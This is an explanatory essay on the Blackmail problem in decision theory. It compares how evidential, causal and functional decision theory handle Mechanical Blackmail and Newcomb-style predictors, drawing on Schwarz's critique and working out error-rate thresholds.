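# The Blackmail Problem and Functional Decision Theory: Refusing to Pay When Predictors Rarely Err

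## What is the Blackmail problem?

The Blackmail problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she may be uncertain what her options will lead to. A blackmailer who predicts people very accurately sends threats only to those she expects to pay. She almost never threatens someone who would refuse, and almost always threatens someone who would pay. The question is whether to pay once the threat has arrived, when paying costs little and refusing would be ruinous.

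### Donald and Stormy

In the 2018 blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case in which Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy has found out. If she demands hush money and Donald responds by exposing her, his own secret comes out too and both of them suffer, so he does better to pay. Stormy can work this out, which gives her a reason to make the demand. If Donald were irrational enough to expose her however much it harmed him, and Stormy knew it, she would leave him alone. Schwarz uses the case to illustrate what he calls standard lore in decision theory, that in some situations an irrational person ends up better off than a rational one.

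Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT), the subject of Schwarz's post, reject that lore and hold that the person who refuses is the rational one. Schwarz thinks this can't be right, and he uses a starker case to show why. In it, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Defenders of FDT say you should refuse, because people who don't pay are seldom threatened. Schwarz considers this irrelevant because you have already been threatened: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

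Schwarz adds two clarifications, and the case depends on both. The first is that the blackmailer predicts your reaction extremely reliably, but not infallibly. If she were infallible and threatened only people who will pay, she would never threaten a refuser, so a case in which someone is threatened and refuses would be contradictory. One participant made this complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, a discussion of the post on the web forum LessWrong, and added that failing in impossible situations doesn't count against a decision theory. Another answered that a follower of FDT can still face a blackmailer who predicts badly or doesn't know what sort of person she is dealing with. That answer seems right for the case he intends. If the blackmailer can err, even rarely, some refusers do receive threats, and each of them loses everything when paying $1 would have prevented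 it.

The other clarification is that you are certain never to face a similar situation again. People who refuse blackmail in ordinary life often do so to protect their reputation, since if they pay once, later blackmailers will learn that threats work. That is a good reason to refuse, and it doesn't require a new decision theory, because refusing causes the reputation. If there will be no later blackmailers, refusing has no later benefit. Any reason to refuse must then come from the connection between the kind of person you are and a prediction that somebody has already made.

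### Mechanical Blackmail

The arguments need numbers, which the story of Donald and Stormy lacks. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had already described a numerical case called Counterfactual Blackmail. In it, a researcher obtains the source code of an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the two of them $150 million each unless the agent wires $100 million within a day, and releases it only when quite sure that the agent will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, restated the problem with smaller sums and called it Mechanical Blackmail. Their version runs as follows.

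1. A blackmailer holds information that incriminates both herself and the agent, and she has written a computer program that will publish it on the internet. She predicts whether the agent would pay on receiving a blackmail letter.
2. If she predicts payment, she runs the program, which automatically sends the agent the letter. If she predicts refusal, she does nothing and the matter ends there.
3. An agent who gets the letter has 24 hours to wire the blackmailer $1,000. Payment stops the program. Nothing else can, and the blackmailer herself has no way of calling it off.
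4. If no payment comes, the program publishes the information, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them.

| What happens | Agent | Blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| No program, no letter | $0 | $0 |
| Letter arrives, agent pays | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Letter arrives, agent refuses | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

The agent knows this whole arrangement, including the blackmailer's decision rule. She doesn't know what the blackmailer has predicted until she receives a letter, since the program runs only if the blackmailer predicts that she will pay.

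The machinery commits the blackmailer to the threat before the victim hears it, so the victim can't reasonably hope that she is bluffing or can be talked out of it, as victims can in most real blackmail. The damage to both parties gives the blackmailer a reason to choose her victims carefully. By the figures in the table, she breaks even only if the chance of payment is about 99.9%, since a single refusal loses her as much as a thousand payments bring in.

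The dollar amounts also stand for everything the agent cares about, as Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate for all their examples. This rules out pride, another familiar reason for refusing, as a separate consideration. Schwarz points out that if Donald were so proud that he would rather be ruined along with Stormy than submit to her, refusing would be what he wanted most. His payoffs would then differ from those in Mechanical Blackmail, where the figures already include any pride the agent has, and exposure is still a thousand times worse for her than paying.

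Yudkowsky and Soares start with a blackmailer who predicts perfectly, then allow her to make mistakes, which is when the dispute becomes serious. She may threaten someone who would refuse, with probability *a* (the false-alarm rate), or leave alone someone who would have paid, with probability *b* (the miss rate). The payment is *c* and the damage from exposure is *D*, which are $1,000 and $1,000,000 in the main example.

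*a* is the share of refusers who get a letter, not the share of letters that go to the wrong people. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009. Out of a million people who would refuse, about 900 get a letter anyway and suffer the full damage. The other 999,100 never learn that she considered them.

The payment was two thirds of the damage in the trading case, but it is a thousandth of the damage in Mechanical Blackmail. This change between the two papers matters because the smaller the payment is relative to the damage, the fewer false alarms it takes to make a policy of refusing worse than paying.

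### Predictors and Newcomb's problem

In this literature, a predictor is anyone or anything that acts on a forecast of what an agent will choose. The standard example comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in a 1969 paper. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The agent's choice cannot change what the boxes contain.

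Descriptions of the problem are usually vague about how the predictor does this. In the examples from *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), she might use a person's age, sex and education, or observe eye movements, body language and neural activity. The difference matters a good deal for FDT because, according to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), the theory applies most clearly when the predictor simulates the agent's own thinking.

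The predictor does not have to be nearly perfect for the puzzle to arise. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) contains a version with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one, where agents who take only the opaque box earn more on average if the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%. With Nozick's amounts, the same calculation gives 50.05%. Blackmail requires a much more accurate predictor. If the demand is $1,000 and the threatened loss is $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if false alarms are rarer than roughly one in a thousand.

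### Three theories of choice

Evidential, causal and functional decision theorists all tell the agent to maximise expected utility. To find the expected utility of an option, she lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

$$EU(X) = \sum_i P_X(o_i)\,U(o_i)$$

Here $U(o_i)$ is how much the agent values outcome $o_i$, and $P_X(o_i)$ is the probability of that outcome supposing she does $X$. The dispute is only about $P_X$, that is, about what else the agent should suppose to be different when she supposes that she takes only box B.

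Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. She holds fixed everything her act cannot influence, including the contents of box B. If *p* is her probability that the million is already there, taking box B alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so she takes both. The predictor can foresee this, so a follower of CDT typically gets $1,000.

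Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act she would most like to learn she had taken, given everything she has observed. If she learned that she had taken only box B, she would be 99% confident that it was full, for an expected $990,000. Taking both would make her 99% confident that box B was empty, for an expected $11,000, so she takes only box B.

A follower of FDT regards her choice as the output of a decision procedure and asks which output would be best, counting everything that depends on it. The predictor has modelled this procedure, so the prediction depends on the output too. Like a follower of EDT, she compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box. Her reason is different, because she counts only the correlations that run through her decision procedure, while a follower of EDT counts them all.

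A variant with two transparent boxes is closer to blackmail. The predictor puts the million in box B only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing both boxes full. When the agent does see both boxes full, EDT no longer favours leaving the $1,000, because she can already see the million and her choice would give her no new evidence about it. Followers of EDT and CDT therefore take everything, while a follower of FDT still leaves the $1,000. The recipient of a blackmail letter is in much the same position, because she knows what the predictor predicted before she has to choose.

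### Acts and policies

In both the transparent case and blackmail, the answer depends on whether one is judging an act or a policy. An act is what the agent does in her particular situation, such as refusing now, with this letter in her hand. A policy is a rule for what to do given each thing she might observe. In Mechanical Blackmail, she has a decision to make only if she gets a letter, so the only relevant policies are "pay if a letter comes" and "refuse if a letter comes".

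Soares and Fallenstein observe that the best act in light of what you have seen is usually also the best policy. This stops being true when someone else predicts your policy and uses that prediction to decide what you will see. Judged as an act after the letter arrives, refusing costs $1,000,000 and paying costs $1,000. Judging refusal as a policy means calculating its expected utility before any letter arrives, which includes the very good chance that none ever will. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, you choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities you held before observing anything. Yudkowsky and Soares say their preferred version of FDT also ranks policies, though they present it as ranking acts for simplicity. They think the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents.

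The contested case is the agent who receives the letter without having committed herself to refusing, and must still decide whether to pay. There is less disagreement about policies chosen in advance. A follower of CDT who was building an agent, and knew that a blackmailer would inspect it, would build one that refuses. Followers of CDT and EDT would even pay for a chance to bind themselves to refusing before the blackmailer makes her prediction. In his 2022 post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz agrees that someone who knows in advance that she will face Newcomb's problem should commit herself to taking one box if she can. But he adds that someone who has bound herself in this way is carrying out a plan when the time comes, and no longer making a decision.

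That agent pays the $1,000 if she follows CDT or EDT. If she follows FDT, she refuses, provided that false alarms are rare enough, even though she can infer from the letter that the blackmailer has mispredicted her and that she is about to lose $1,000,000.

### Where the dispute comes from

Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein did this work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. The institute's interest in the subject was practical, if only indirectly. Soares and Fallenstein argue that people who cannot say, even in theory, what the best decision would be are probably not ready to build highly capable machines that decide well in situations their designers never imagined. A program whose source code others can read is also unusually easy to predict, and therefore easy to blackmail. FDT grew out of several earlier proposals,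 including Dai's and a "timeless" decision theory Yudkowsky published in 2010.

A philosophy journal sent the paper to Schwarz to referee. He recommended accepting a resubmission after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper, which had already gone through one round of revision. Schwarz then published parts of his report, an unusual step for a referee, partly to explain why the theory has had trouble gaining support among academic philosophers.

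He separates his disbelief from his professional verdict, remarking that the arguments in published papers rarely convince him either. He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, neglected similar theories that philosophers had already proposed, and treated CDT and EDT superficially. It also gave no method for working out what would be true if a fixed mathematical function had a different output, which a follower of FDT must suppose whenever she weighs an option she won't take. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap.

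He calls refusing to pay the $1 blackmail insane, while the other side thinks paying is irrational. But he grants that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other would accept.

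## Why do causal and evidential decision theory pay while functional decision theory refuses?

Followers of the three theories can agree on every fact in Mechanical Blackmail, including how often the blackmailer errs and what a letter implies about her prediction. They disagree about what to imagine when they consider refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares call the imagined scenario a hypothetical and compare it to notes on scratch paper. The agent makes one for each option, without having to believe it is true, works out how she would do in it, and takes the option whose hypothetical looks best.

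The earlier formula for expected utility needs one addition, because the agent has now seen a letter. If $e$ is everything she has observed, the expected utility of an option $X$ is

$$EU(X) = \sum_i P(X \hookrightarrow o_i;\, e)\,U(o_i)$$

The term with the hooked arrow is the probability of outcome $o_i$ in the hypothetical where the agent does $X$ after observing $e$. Each theory constructs that hypothetical differently. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the theories with an evidential agent named Eve, a causal agent named Carl and a functional agent named Fiona.

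### Eve conditions on her act

Eve has probabilities for everything, including what she herself will do. To imagine an act, she adds it to the things she takes as known and updates her other probabilities, as she would on any piece of news. She chooses

$$\underset{X}{\arg\max}\; E(V \mid \text{OBS}=e,\ \text{ACT}=X)$$

Here $V$ is the utility of the outcome and $E$ is its average, weighted by probability. OBS is what Eve observes, ACT is what she does, and "arg max" picks out the act with the highest average. Once the letter has come, the two averages are

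$$E(V \mid \text{OBS}=\text{letter},\ \text{ACT}=\text{pay}) = -\$1{,}000$$

$$E(V \mid \text{OBS}=\text{letter},\ \text{ACT}=\text{refuse}) = -\$1{,}000{,}000$$

Neither calculation involves any real averaging, since the letter and the act together settle what happens. The program is running, and it stops if Eve pays and publishes if she doesn't. The false-alarm rate appears in neither calculation, so the blackmailer's accuracy makes no difference to Eve's choice. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box because doing so is evidence that the box she can't see into is full. In Mechanical Blackmail, she already knows from the letter that the program is running, so refusing to pay gives her no evidence that it isn't.

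The false-alarm rate does affect how likely she thinks she is to pay. Suppose she thought beforehand that she was equally likely to pay or refuse, and that the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and 0.09% of those who would refuse. The letter then lowers her probability of refusing from 50% to about 0.09%. But this doesn't change either of the two averages, because one is calculated by assuming that she pays and the other by assuming that she refuses.

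Against an infallible blackmailer, the second average, the one for refusing, is undefined. Nobody who will refuse ever gets a letter, so the combination of a letter and a refusal has probability zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability would have Eve divide by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares have her exclude such acts, so she pays because paying is the only option left.

Their rule also has the odd effect of making Eve refuse if the blackmailer sometimes errs and she was certain from the start that she would refuse, because she then cannot consider paying. Schwarz objects to the rule itself. He points out that many people have argued that expectations can make sense even when they are conditional on something with probability zero, and he sees no reason to rank an undefined value below every number. This dispute doesn't affect the standard case, in which the blackmailer occasionally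 errs and Eve isn't certain what she will do, so she compares the two losses and pays.

### Carl intervenes on his act

Carl's probabilities come with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. He uses an operation called *do*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for such graphs. To imagine refusing, Carl sets his act to "refuse", follows the arrows that lead out of it, and recalculates whatever he finds along them. He leaves everything else as it was. He chooses

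$$\underset{X}{\arg\max}\; E(V \mid do(\text{ACT}=X),\ \text{OBS}=e)$$

In Mechanical Blackmail, Carl's predisposition influences both his later act and the blackmailer's prediction. The prediction determines whether a letter comes, and the letter and the act together determine the outcome. The act has no causal effect on the prediction, so refusing cannot change whether the letter came. If Carl refuses after receiving it, the program keeps running and he loses $1,000,000, whereas if he pays, he loses $1,000.

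These figures are the same as Eve's, and again they don't depend on the false-alarm rate. Carl would have ignored that rate even before opening the letter, because he never treats his act as evidence about a prediction somebody has already made. Eve ignores it only because she has seen the letter, so her act gives her no further evidence.

Carl can also argue, without using probabilities, that paying dominates refusing. If the blackmailer has already started the program, being someone who pays saves him $999,000, and if she hasn't, it costs him nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this isn't a separate argument for CDT, because holding the prediction fixed while varying the act already assumes Carl's way of imagining the alternatives. Fiona instead holds fixed the connection between her decision and the prediction, so she calculates that refusing an infallible blackmailer leaves her $1,000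 better off.

They also think that Carl constructs his hypotheticals badly. He knows that the blackmailer almost never threatens a refuser, yet whenever he imagines refusing, he imagines that she has just threatened him. If she were infallible, he would be imagining something impossible. They think he imagines changing his physical act without changing the output of his decision procedure, like someone who imagines a working calculator displaying the wrong sum.

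Schwarz, writing about Newcomb's problem, denies that followers of CDT imagine this. He says that when they ask what would happen if you took one box, they imagine a scenario where your decision procedure also outputs "one box". His answer seems right for a blackmailer who sometimes errs. When Carl imagines refusing, he is imagining that she made one of her rare mistakes, and if he did refuse, she would have made one.

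### Fiona intervenes on her decision function

Fiona's graph contains everyday facts like Carl's, but also variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. One might stand for the value of 6288 + 1048, with nearly all its probability on 7336. Another stands for the output of the procedure by which Fiona makes decisions. When she weighs her options, she intervenes on that variable, where Carl intervenes on his act:

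$$\underset{X}{\arg\max}\; E\big(V \mid do(F_e = X)\big)$$

$F_e$ is the output of Fiona's decision function when its input is $e$. She can use this variable in the calculation that determines its value without circularity, because she only needs a name for the output, and she can name it before she knows its value, just as one can write "6288 + 1048" before doing the sum.

In Mechanical Blackmail, the two variables that matter are $F_{\text{letter}}$, Fiona's output if she sees a letter, and $F_{\text{none}}$, her output if she sees nothing. One arrow runs from $F_{\text{letter}}$ to the blackmailer's prediction, because the blackmailer is trying to predict that output, and another runs from $F_{\text{letter}}$ to Fiona's act. The prediction also has an arrow to the act, because it determines which output controls the act. If the blackmailer predicts that Fiona will pay, she gets a letter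 and $F_{\text{letter}}$ controls what she does. If the blackmailer predicts that she will refuse, she gets no letter and $F_{\text{none}}$ controls it. Yudkowsky and Soares take this graph as part of the problem, since nobody has a general method for drawing one.

In her first hypothetical, Fiona sets $F_{\text{letter}}$ to "pay". The change passes along one arrow to the blackmailer, who predicts payment and sends the letter, and along the other to Fiona's act, so that she pays. She loses the payment *c*, except in the cases where the blackmailer overlooks her, which have probability *b*:

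$$E\big(V \mid do(F_{\text{letter}} = \text{pay})\big) = -(1-b)\,c$$

In the second, she sets $F_{\text{letter}}$ to "refuse". The blackmailer now almost certainly predicts refusal and sends nothing, which costs Fiona nothing. With probability *a*, a letter comes anyway. She refuses, and suffers the damage *D*:

$$E\big(V \mid do(F_{\text{letter}} = \text{refuse})\big) = -a\,D$$

Against an infallible blackmailer, the expected value of paying is −$1,000 and that of refusing is $0. If the blackmailer never overlooks a payer but has a false-alarm rate of 0.0009, paying still has an expected value of −$1,000, while refusing has an expected value of −$900. Fiona refuses in both cases, though she would pay if false alarms were common enough.

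Eve and Carl both assume the letter has arrived, whether they imagine paying or refusing. Fiona gives the letter a probability close to 1 when she imagines paying and close to 0 when she imagines refusing. Her disagreement with the other two comes entirely from this difference.

*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states the theory more briefly. An agent following FDT looks for the output of its decision algorithm with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". In Mechanical Blackmail there are, roughly, two instances. Fiona runs her procedure when a letter comes, and the blackmailer runs a model of it beforehand to predict her response. Carl considers only the effects of his own act, while Fiona also considers the effects of the model's output. When the model refuses to pay, the blackmailer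 usually sends no letter.

### What Fiona does with the letter

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) gives a similar set of formulas and lists the agent's observations among the inputs to her decision algorithm, alongside her probabilities and utilities. When the letter arrives, Eve and Carl discard every possibility in which it didn't come. Fiona instead uses the letter to choose which variable to intervene on. Since she has seen one, she intervenes on $F_{\text{letter}}$, and if she had seen nothing, she would have intervened on $F_{\text{none}}$. She then averages over all the possibilities, including those in which no letter comes.

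Fiona's decision is like filling in a card with two blank lines, one headed "if a letter comes" and the other "if no letter comes". When a letter comes, she has to fill in the first line. Under FDT, she doesn't judge that entry only by what happens once a letter has come, because the blackmailer made a very good guess at the entry and used it to decide whether to send one. In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, which ranks policies, she fills in both lines at once and then follows the one that applies. Both versions lead her to the same choice in Mechanical Blackmail.

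She may seem to be ignoring the most important thing she knows. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this objection themselves, and they answer that she does respond to the letter, by changing the place where she intervenes. That is true, but it is a much weaker response than Eve's or Carl's, and her refusal depends on its being weaker. If she intervened on $F_{\text{letter}}$ and then also conditioned on having received the letter, she would get

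$$E\big(V \mid do(F_{\text{letter}} = \text{pay}),\ \text{OBS}=\text{letter}\big) = -\$1{,}000$$

$$E\big(V \mid do(F_{\text{letter}} = \text{refuse}),\ \text{OBS}=\text{letter}\big) = -\$1{,}000{,}000$$

and she would pay, like the others. So it isn't enough for her to intervene on her decision function instead of her act. She must also leave the letter out of the expectation.

Yudkowsky and Soares are not consistent about this in their own notation. When they work through Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, they write that Fiona, on seeing both boxes full, maximises

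$$E\big(V \mid do(F_{\text{full}} = X),\ \text{OBS}=\text{full}\big)$$

Under a literal reading of this expression, she takes both boxes. The expectation is conditioned on her observation that box B is full, so B is certain to be full whatever she decides. Leaving the $1,000 behind is therefore worth $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000.

They then carry out a different calculation. They value leaving the $1,000 behind at $990,000, plus a little for the 1% of cases in which the predictor errs and Fiona finds box B empty. They could include those cases only if she hasn't discarded them. If she takes the $1,000 whenever box B is empty, the totals are $990,010 for leaving it behind when both boxes are full and $11,000 for taking everything (a misprint in the paper obscures the second figure). Their general formula for FDT doesn't condition the expectation on an observation,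 and neither does this calculation, so the observation in the printed expression looks like a slip. Anyone who applied that expression to Mechanical Blackmail would wrongly conclude that FDT favours paying.

Soares and Fallenstein offer an intuition for choosing this way. The agent acts, in a sense, as if it could not tell whether it was really looking at the threat or was only part of the blackmailer's prediction. The blackmailer has to work out what the agent would do if threatened, so her model reproduces, more or less faithfully, any reasoning the agent does when facing a real threat.

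A LessWrong user called dxu took this idea further in an argument that a commenter quoted under Schwarz's post. Dxu argued that the person facing the blackmailer might be the real you or a merely hypothetical version, and that which one you are depends on whether you pay. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice.

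Fiona doesn't need dxu's claim. By Yudkowsky and Soares's account, she knows as she holds the letter that the blackmailer has predicted wrongly, and she knows what will happen if she refuses. She doesn't think she can change the past, and if she has studied physics, she will say that no signal travels from her decision back to the prediction. She considers the hypothetical in which no letter came in order to choose, and she can do this while certain that a letter did come. Doubting her own reality might make the hypothetical seem more natural, but the calculation doesn't depend on that doubt.

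### Before the letter, and before the prediction

Eve and Carl would both commit to refusing if asked early enough. The table shows what each agent compares at different times, assuming a false-alarm rate of 0.0009 and a blackmailer who never overlooks a payer. In the fifth row, *q* is Carl's probability that the program is already running.

| Who is choosing, and when | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
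|---|---|---|---|
| Eve, with the letter in hand | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pay |
| Carl, with the letter in hand | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pay |
| Eve, choosing a policy before she sees any letter | −$1,000 | −$900 | Refuse |
| Carl, choosing a policy before the prediction | −$1,000 | −$900 | Refuse |
| Carl, choosing a policy after the prediction but before any letter | −$1,000 × *q* | −$1,000,000 × *q* | Pay |
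| Fiona, at any of these times | −$1,000 | −$900 | Refuse |

Before the prediction, Carl has an ordinary causal reason to bind himself to refuse. The blackmailer will take his commitment into account, so Carl's graph has an arrow from the commitment to the prediction. Binding himself lowers the probability of a letter from 1 to 0.0009. At these rates he would pay up to $100 to bind himself, and against an infallible blackmailer he would pay up to $1,000, the full amount he would otherwise hand over.

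Eve's reason concerns evidence. She hasn't yet seen a letter, so she doesn't condition on one, and the value of a policy of refusing is

$$E(V \mid \text{POLICY} = \text{refuse}) = -a\,D$$

which is the same as Fiona's figure. Learning that she was going to refuse any blackmailer would be good news, because people who refuse seldom hear from one. In this problem, then, Eve and Fiona part ways only because Eve updates on the letter. If Eve chose a policy by the probabilities she had at the start, and kept to it, she would refuse whenever Fiona does.

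Carl and Eve have different deadlines for committing to refuse. Suppose the blackmailer has made her prediction but Carl has not yet checked his post. It is already too late for Carl, because nothing he does now can influence whether the program is running, and if it is, a policy of refusing can only make things worse. Eve will still commit at this stage, provided that the blackmailer was good at predicting whether Eve would. It becomes too late for Eve only when she opens the letter.

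Soares and Fallenstein built a case called Retro Blackmail around Carl's deadline. It has the same virus and sums as their stock-trading example, but the researcher now works from a copy of the agent's original source code. After she obtains the copy and before she decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will never pay. The researcher knows this and has to predict whether it will do so.

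An agent that follows CDT does not modify itself to refuse blackmail. It reasons that the researcher's prediction depends on what her copy of the agent would do, which it cannot now influence. If the copy would make the change, no threat will come anyway, and if it would not, the threat will come and the agent will do better if it can still pay. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might even spend $49 million to avoid the change, since refusing a threat would cost it $50 million more than paying. The researcher can foresee this, so she releases the virus.

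This is why FDT has to differ from CDT in two ways. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT in which the agent chooses the best policy without first updating on what it has seen. This agent refuses in the original trading case, where what it is like still causally influences the prediction. It pays in Retro Blackmail because the researcher already has a copy of it, which its choice of policy cannot influence. To refuse there, an agent must treat the copy's output as varying with its own and must not update on the threat when it arrives.

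### Refusing without a letter

Schwarz's most precise complaint about functional decision theory is that in Blackmail, Fiona judges refusing by looking only at scenarios in which she doesn't refuse. This is true if the blackmailer is infallible. When she sets $F_{\text{letter}}$ to "refuse", no letter comes, so she has no demand to turn down. The $0 that makes refusing attractive is the value of not being blackmailed.

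If the blackmailer can err, the complaint needs a small correction. In 0.09% of the cases Fiona considers, she gets a letter and refuses, and her whole expected loss of $900 comes from those cases. But she has no letter to refuse in the other 99.91%, and refusing has the better expected outcome only because those cases are so probable.

This is a problem for how Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the theory. They describe the hooked arrow as covering what happens when the agent does $X$ after observing $e$, and say that the three theories differ only in how they interpret the arrow. Yet in Fiona's second hypothetical, she usually neither observes the letter nor refuses anything. Schwarz points out that in English it is trivially true that if Fiona refused, she would be refusing. So Fiona can't be working out what would happen if she refused.

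Some passages in the paper do suggest that she is asking what would be the case if she chose a given act. Schwarz says this would make FDT a special case of CDT as several of CDT's main defenders understand it, since they evaluate acts the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares would then need to argue that their answers to such questions are right. Schwarz gives the example of a transparent box that you can see is empty. If someone asks what would happen if you took only that box, the natural answer is that you would get an empty box, but on this reading of FDT the correct answer is that you would find a million in it.

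Schwarz concedes that the question can also be read in a way philosophers call backtracking, which means reasoning from the supposed act back to what must have led up to it. On this reading, if Fiona were to refuse, the blackmailer would have foreseen it and sent no letter. This can sound right when the predictor is very reliable, but "if she refuses, the program will publish" is still true, and it is much more natural to say when the predictor is less reliable.

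He recommends dropping every claim about what would happen if the agent performed the act. To evaluate an act A in a decision problem P, a follower of FDT should instead suppose that FDT outputs A in P, and ask how good the outcome would be. Other passages in the paper already describe the evaluation this way, and the formula with $F_e$ fits this description better than the one in terms of acts.

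The restatement removes the contradiction because a function can have an output for an input that nobody ever supplies, just as 6288 + 1048 has a value whether or not anyone adds it up. So "FDT outputs refusal when a letter comes" can be true in a world where no letter comes.

The formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* can almost handle Mechanical Blackmail. Levinstein and Soares sum up their theory as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action", and in their formula the probability of each state of the world does depend on what the algorithm outputs. But they multiply that probability by the utility of performing the act in that state, so applying the formula to Mechanical Blackmail requires a value for refusing when there is no letter. The obvious value is $0, provided it is understood as the value of being left alone.

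Schwarz thinks the restatement also exposes a problem with FDT's mathematical justification. Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem of the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from more basic conditions on preference and belief. They say the theorem covers FDT as well as CDT. Schwarz reads one of its conditions as requiring that an act count as performed on the supposition used to evaluate it. Fiona breaks this condition in Blackmail, because if she supposes that FDT outputs refusal, she will probably have nothing to refuse. His point means that FDT cannot simply rely on a justification worked out for CDT, though it doesn't show that refusing is wrong.

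He also wonders why the supposition has to be about FDT in general. Fiona could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who refuses in this problem". Some possible agents do refuse, so she wouldn't have to imagine a fixed function giving an output that it doesn't give. In Mechanical Blackmail this would lead to the same −$900, because the blackmailer predicts only her. The two suppositions can give different results when other people's choices also depend on what FDT recommends.

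With either supposition, Fiona can accept everything Eve and Carl say about her situation. She agrees that the letter has come, and that she will lose $1,000,000 if she refuses and $1,000 if she pays. But she disagrees that she should base her choice on those figures.

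## How rare must the predictor's errors be?

Fiona's figures depend on how often the blackmailer errs, so she won't refuse every demand. Refusing costs her *aD* on average and paying costs (1 − *b*)*c*, so she refuses when

$$aD < (1-b)\,c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad a < (1-b)\,\frac{c}{D}$$

If the blackmailer never overlooks a payer (*b* = 0), a demand of $1,000 and damage of $1,000,000 put the threshold at 0.1%, or one refuser in a thousand. Fiona refuses if false alarms are rarer than that and pays if they are more common. At exactly 0.1% she is indifferent, since either policy costs $1,000 on average.

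The false-alarm rate in Yudkowsky and Soares's example is 0.09%, just under this threshold, so Fiona refuses. They add that Fiona would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. That can't be right, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average, and Fiona would be paying a blackmailer who sends false alarms about eight times less often than the one Fiona refuses. They probably meant 0.11%, which is 0.0011 as a decimal. At that rate refusing costs $1,100 on average, so Fiona pays. The rest of their argument doesn't depend on this figure.

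### False alarms and misses

Both kinds of error make paying look better, but false alarms, which ruin people who would have refused, have a much larger effect than misses, which spare people who would have paid. In the main example, each extra percentage point of false alarms adds $10,000 to the average cost of refusing, while each extra percentage point of misses takes $10 off the average cost of paying. The ratio between these effects is *D*/*c*, which is 1,000 here.

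If a blackmailer overlooks half of all payers, the threshold only falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. Misses become important when they are very common. Suppose a blackmailer threatens 1% of payers and 0.01% of refusers. Her false-alarm rate is a tenth of the usual threshold, but Fiona should pay her, because refusing costs $100 on average and paying costs only $10.

Rearranging the condition shows why:

$$\frac{1-b}{a} > \frac{D}{c}$$

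The left side is how many times more likely a payer is than a refuser to get a letter. In Mechanical Blackmail, this ratio must exceed a thousand for refusing to be the better policy. A blackmailer who rarely writes to anyone will send few letters to refusers, but that supports Fiona's case for refusing only if the blackmailer is also extremely good at telling payers from refusers.

Descriptions of predictors usually give a single accuracy figure, such as "right 99% of the time". One number is enough only if the predictor does equally well with both kinds of people. If she is right with probability *p* about anyone, then *a* and *b* are both 1 − *p*, and the condition for refusing becomes

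$$p > \frac{D}{D+c}$$

For Mechanical Blackmail this gives about 99.9%.

One reply to Schwarz on LessWrong uses a single figure of this sort for the story of Donald and Stormy. In that reply, Donald loses 1 unit of utility if he pays and 9 if he refuses after a threat, and he loses nothing if Stormy leaves him alone. Stormy predicts him correctly with probability *p*. If he would refuse, she threatens him only when she is wrong, and if he would pay, she threatens him only when she is right. His two expected utilities are

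$$EU(\text{refuse}) = p \times 0 + (1-p)\times(-9) = 9p - 9$$

$$EU(\text{pay}) = p \times (-1) + (1-p)\times 0 = -p$$

They are equal when 10*p* = 9, so under FDT, Donald should refuse if Stormy's accuracy is above 0.9 and pay if it is below.

The calculation is correct, but it depends on the assumption that Stormy fails to threaten people who would pay exactly as often as she threatens people who would refuse. If she threatened everyone who would pay, Donald could tolerate a false-alarm rate of up to one in nine (about 11.1%) rather than 10%. With the amounts in Mechanical Blackmail, the same change raises the threshold only from 0.0999% to 0.1%.

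A single accuracy figure is much more misleading when it is an average over a whole population. Suppose 990,000 people would pay a certain blackmailer, 10,000 would refuse, and she makes 500 mistakes about them. Whichever kind of mistakes they are, her overall accuracy is 99.95%, which is above the 99.9% that the formula for *p* requires. If all 500 are misses, no refuser gets a letter and refusing costs nothing. If all 500 are false alarms, one refuser in twenty gets a letter, refusing costs $50,000 on average, and Fiona should pay.

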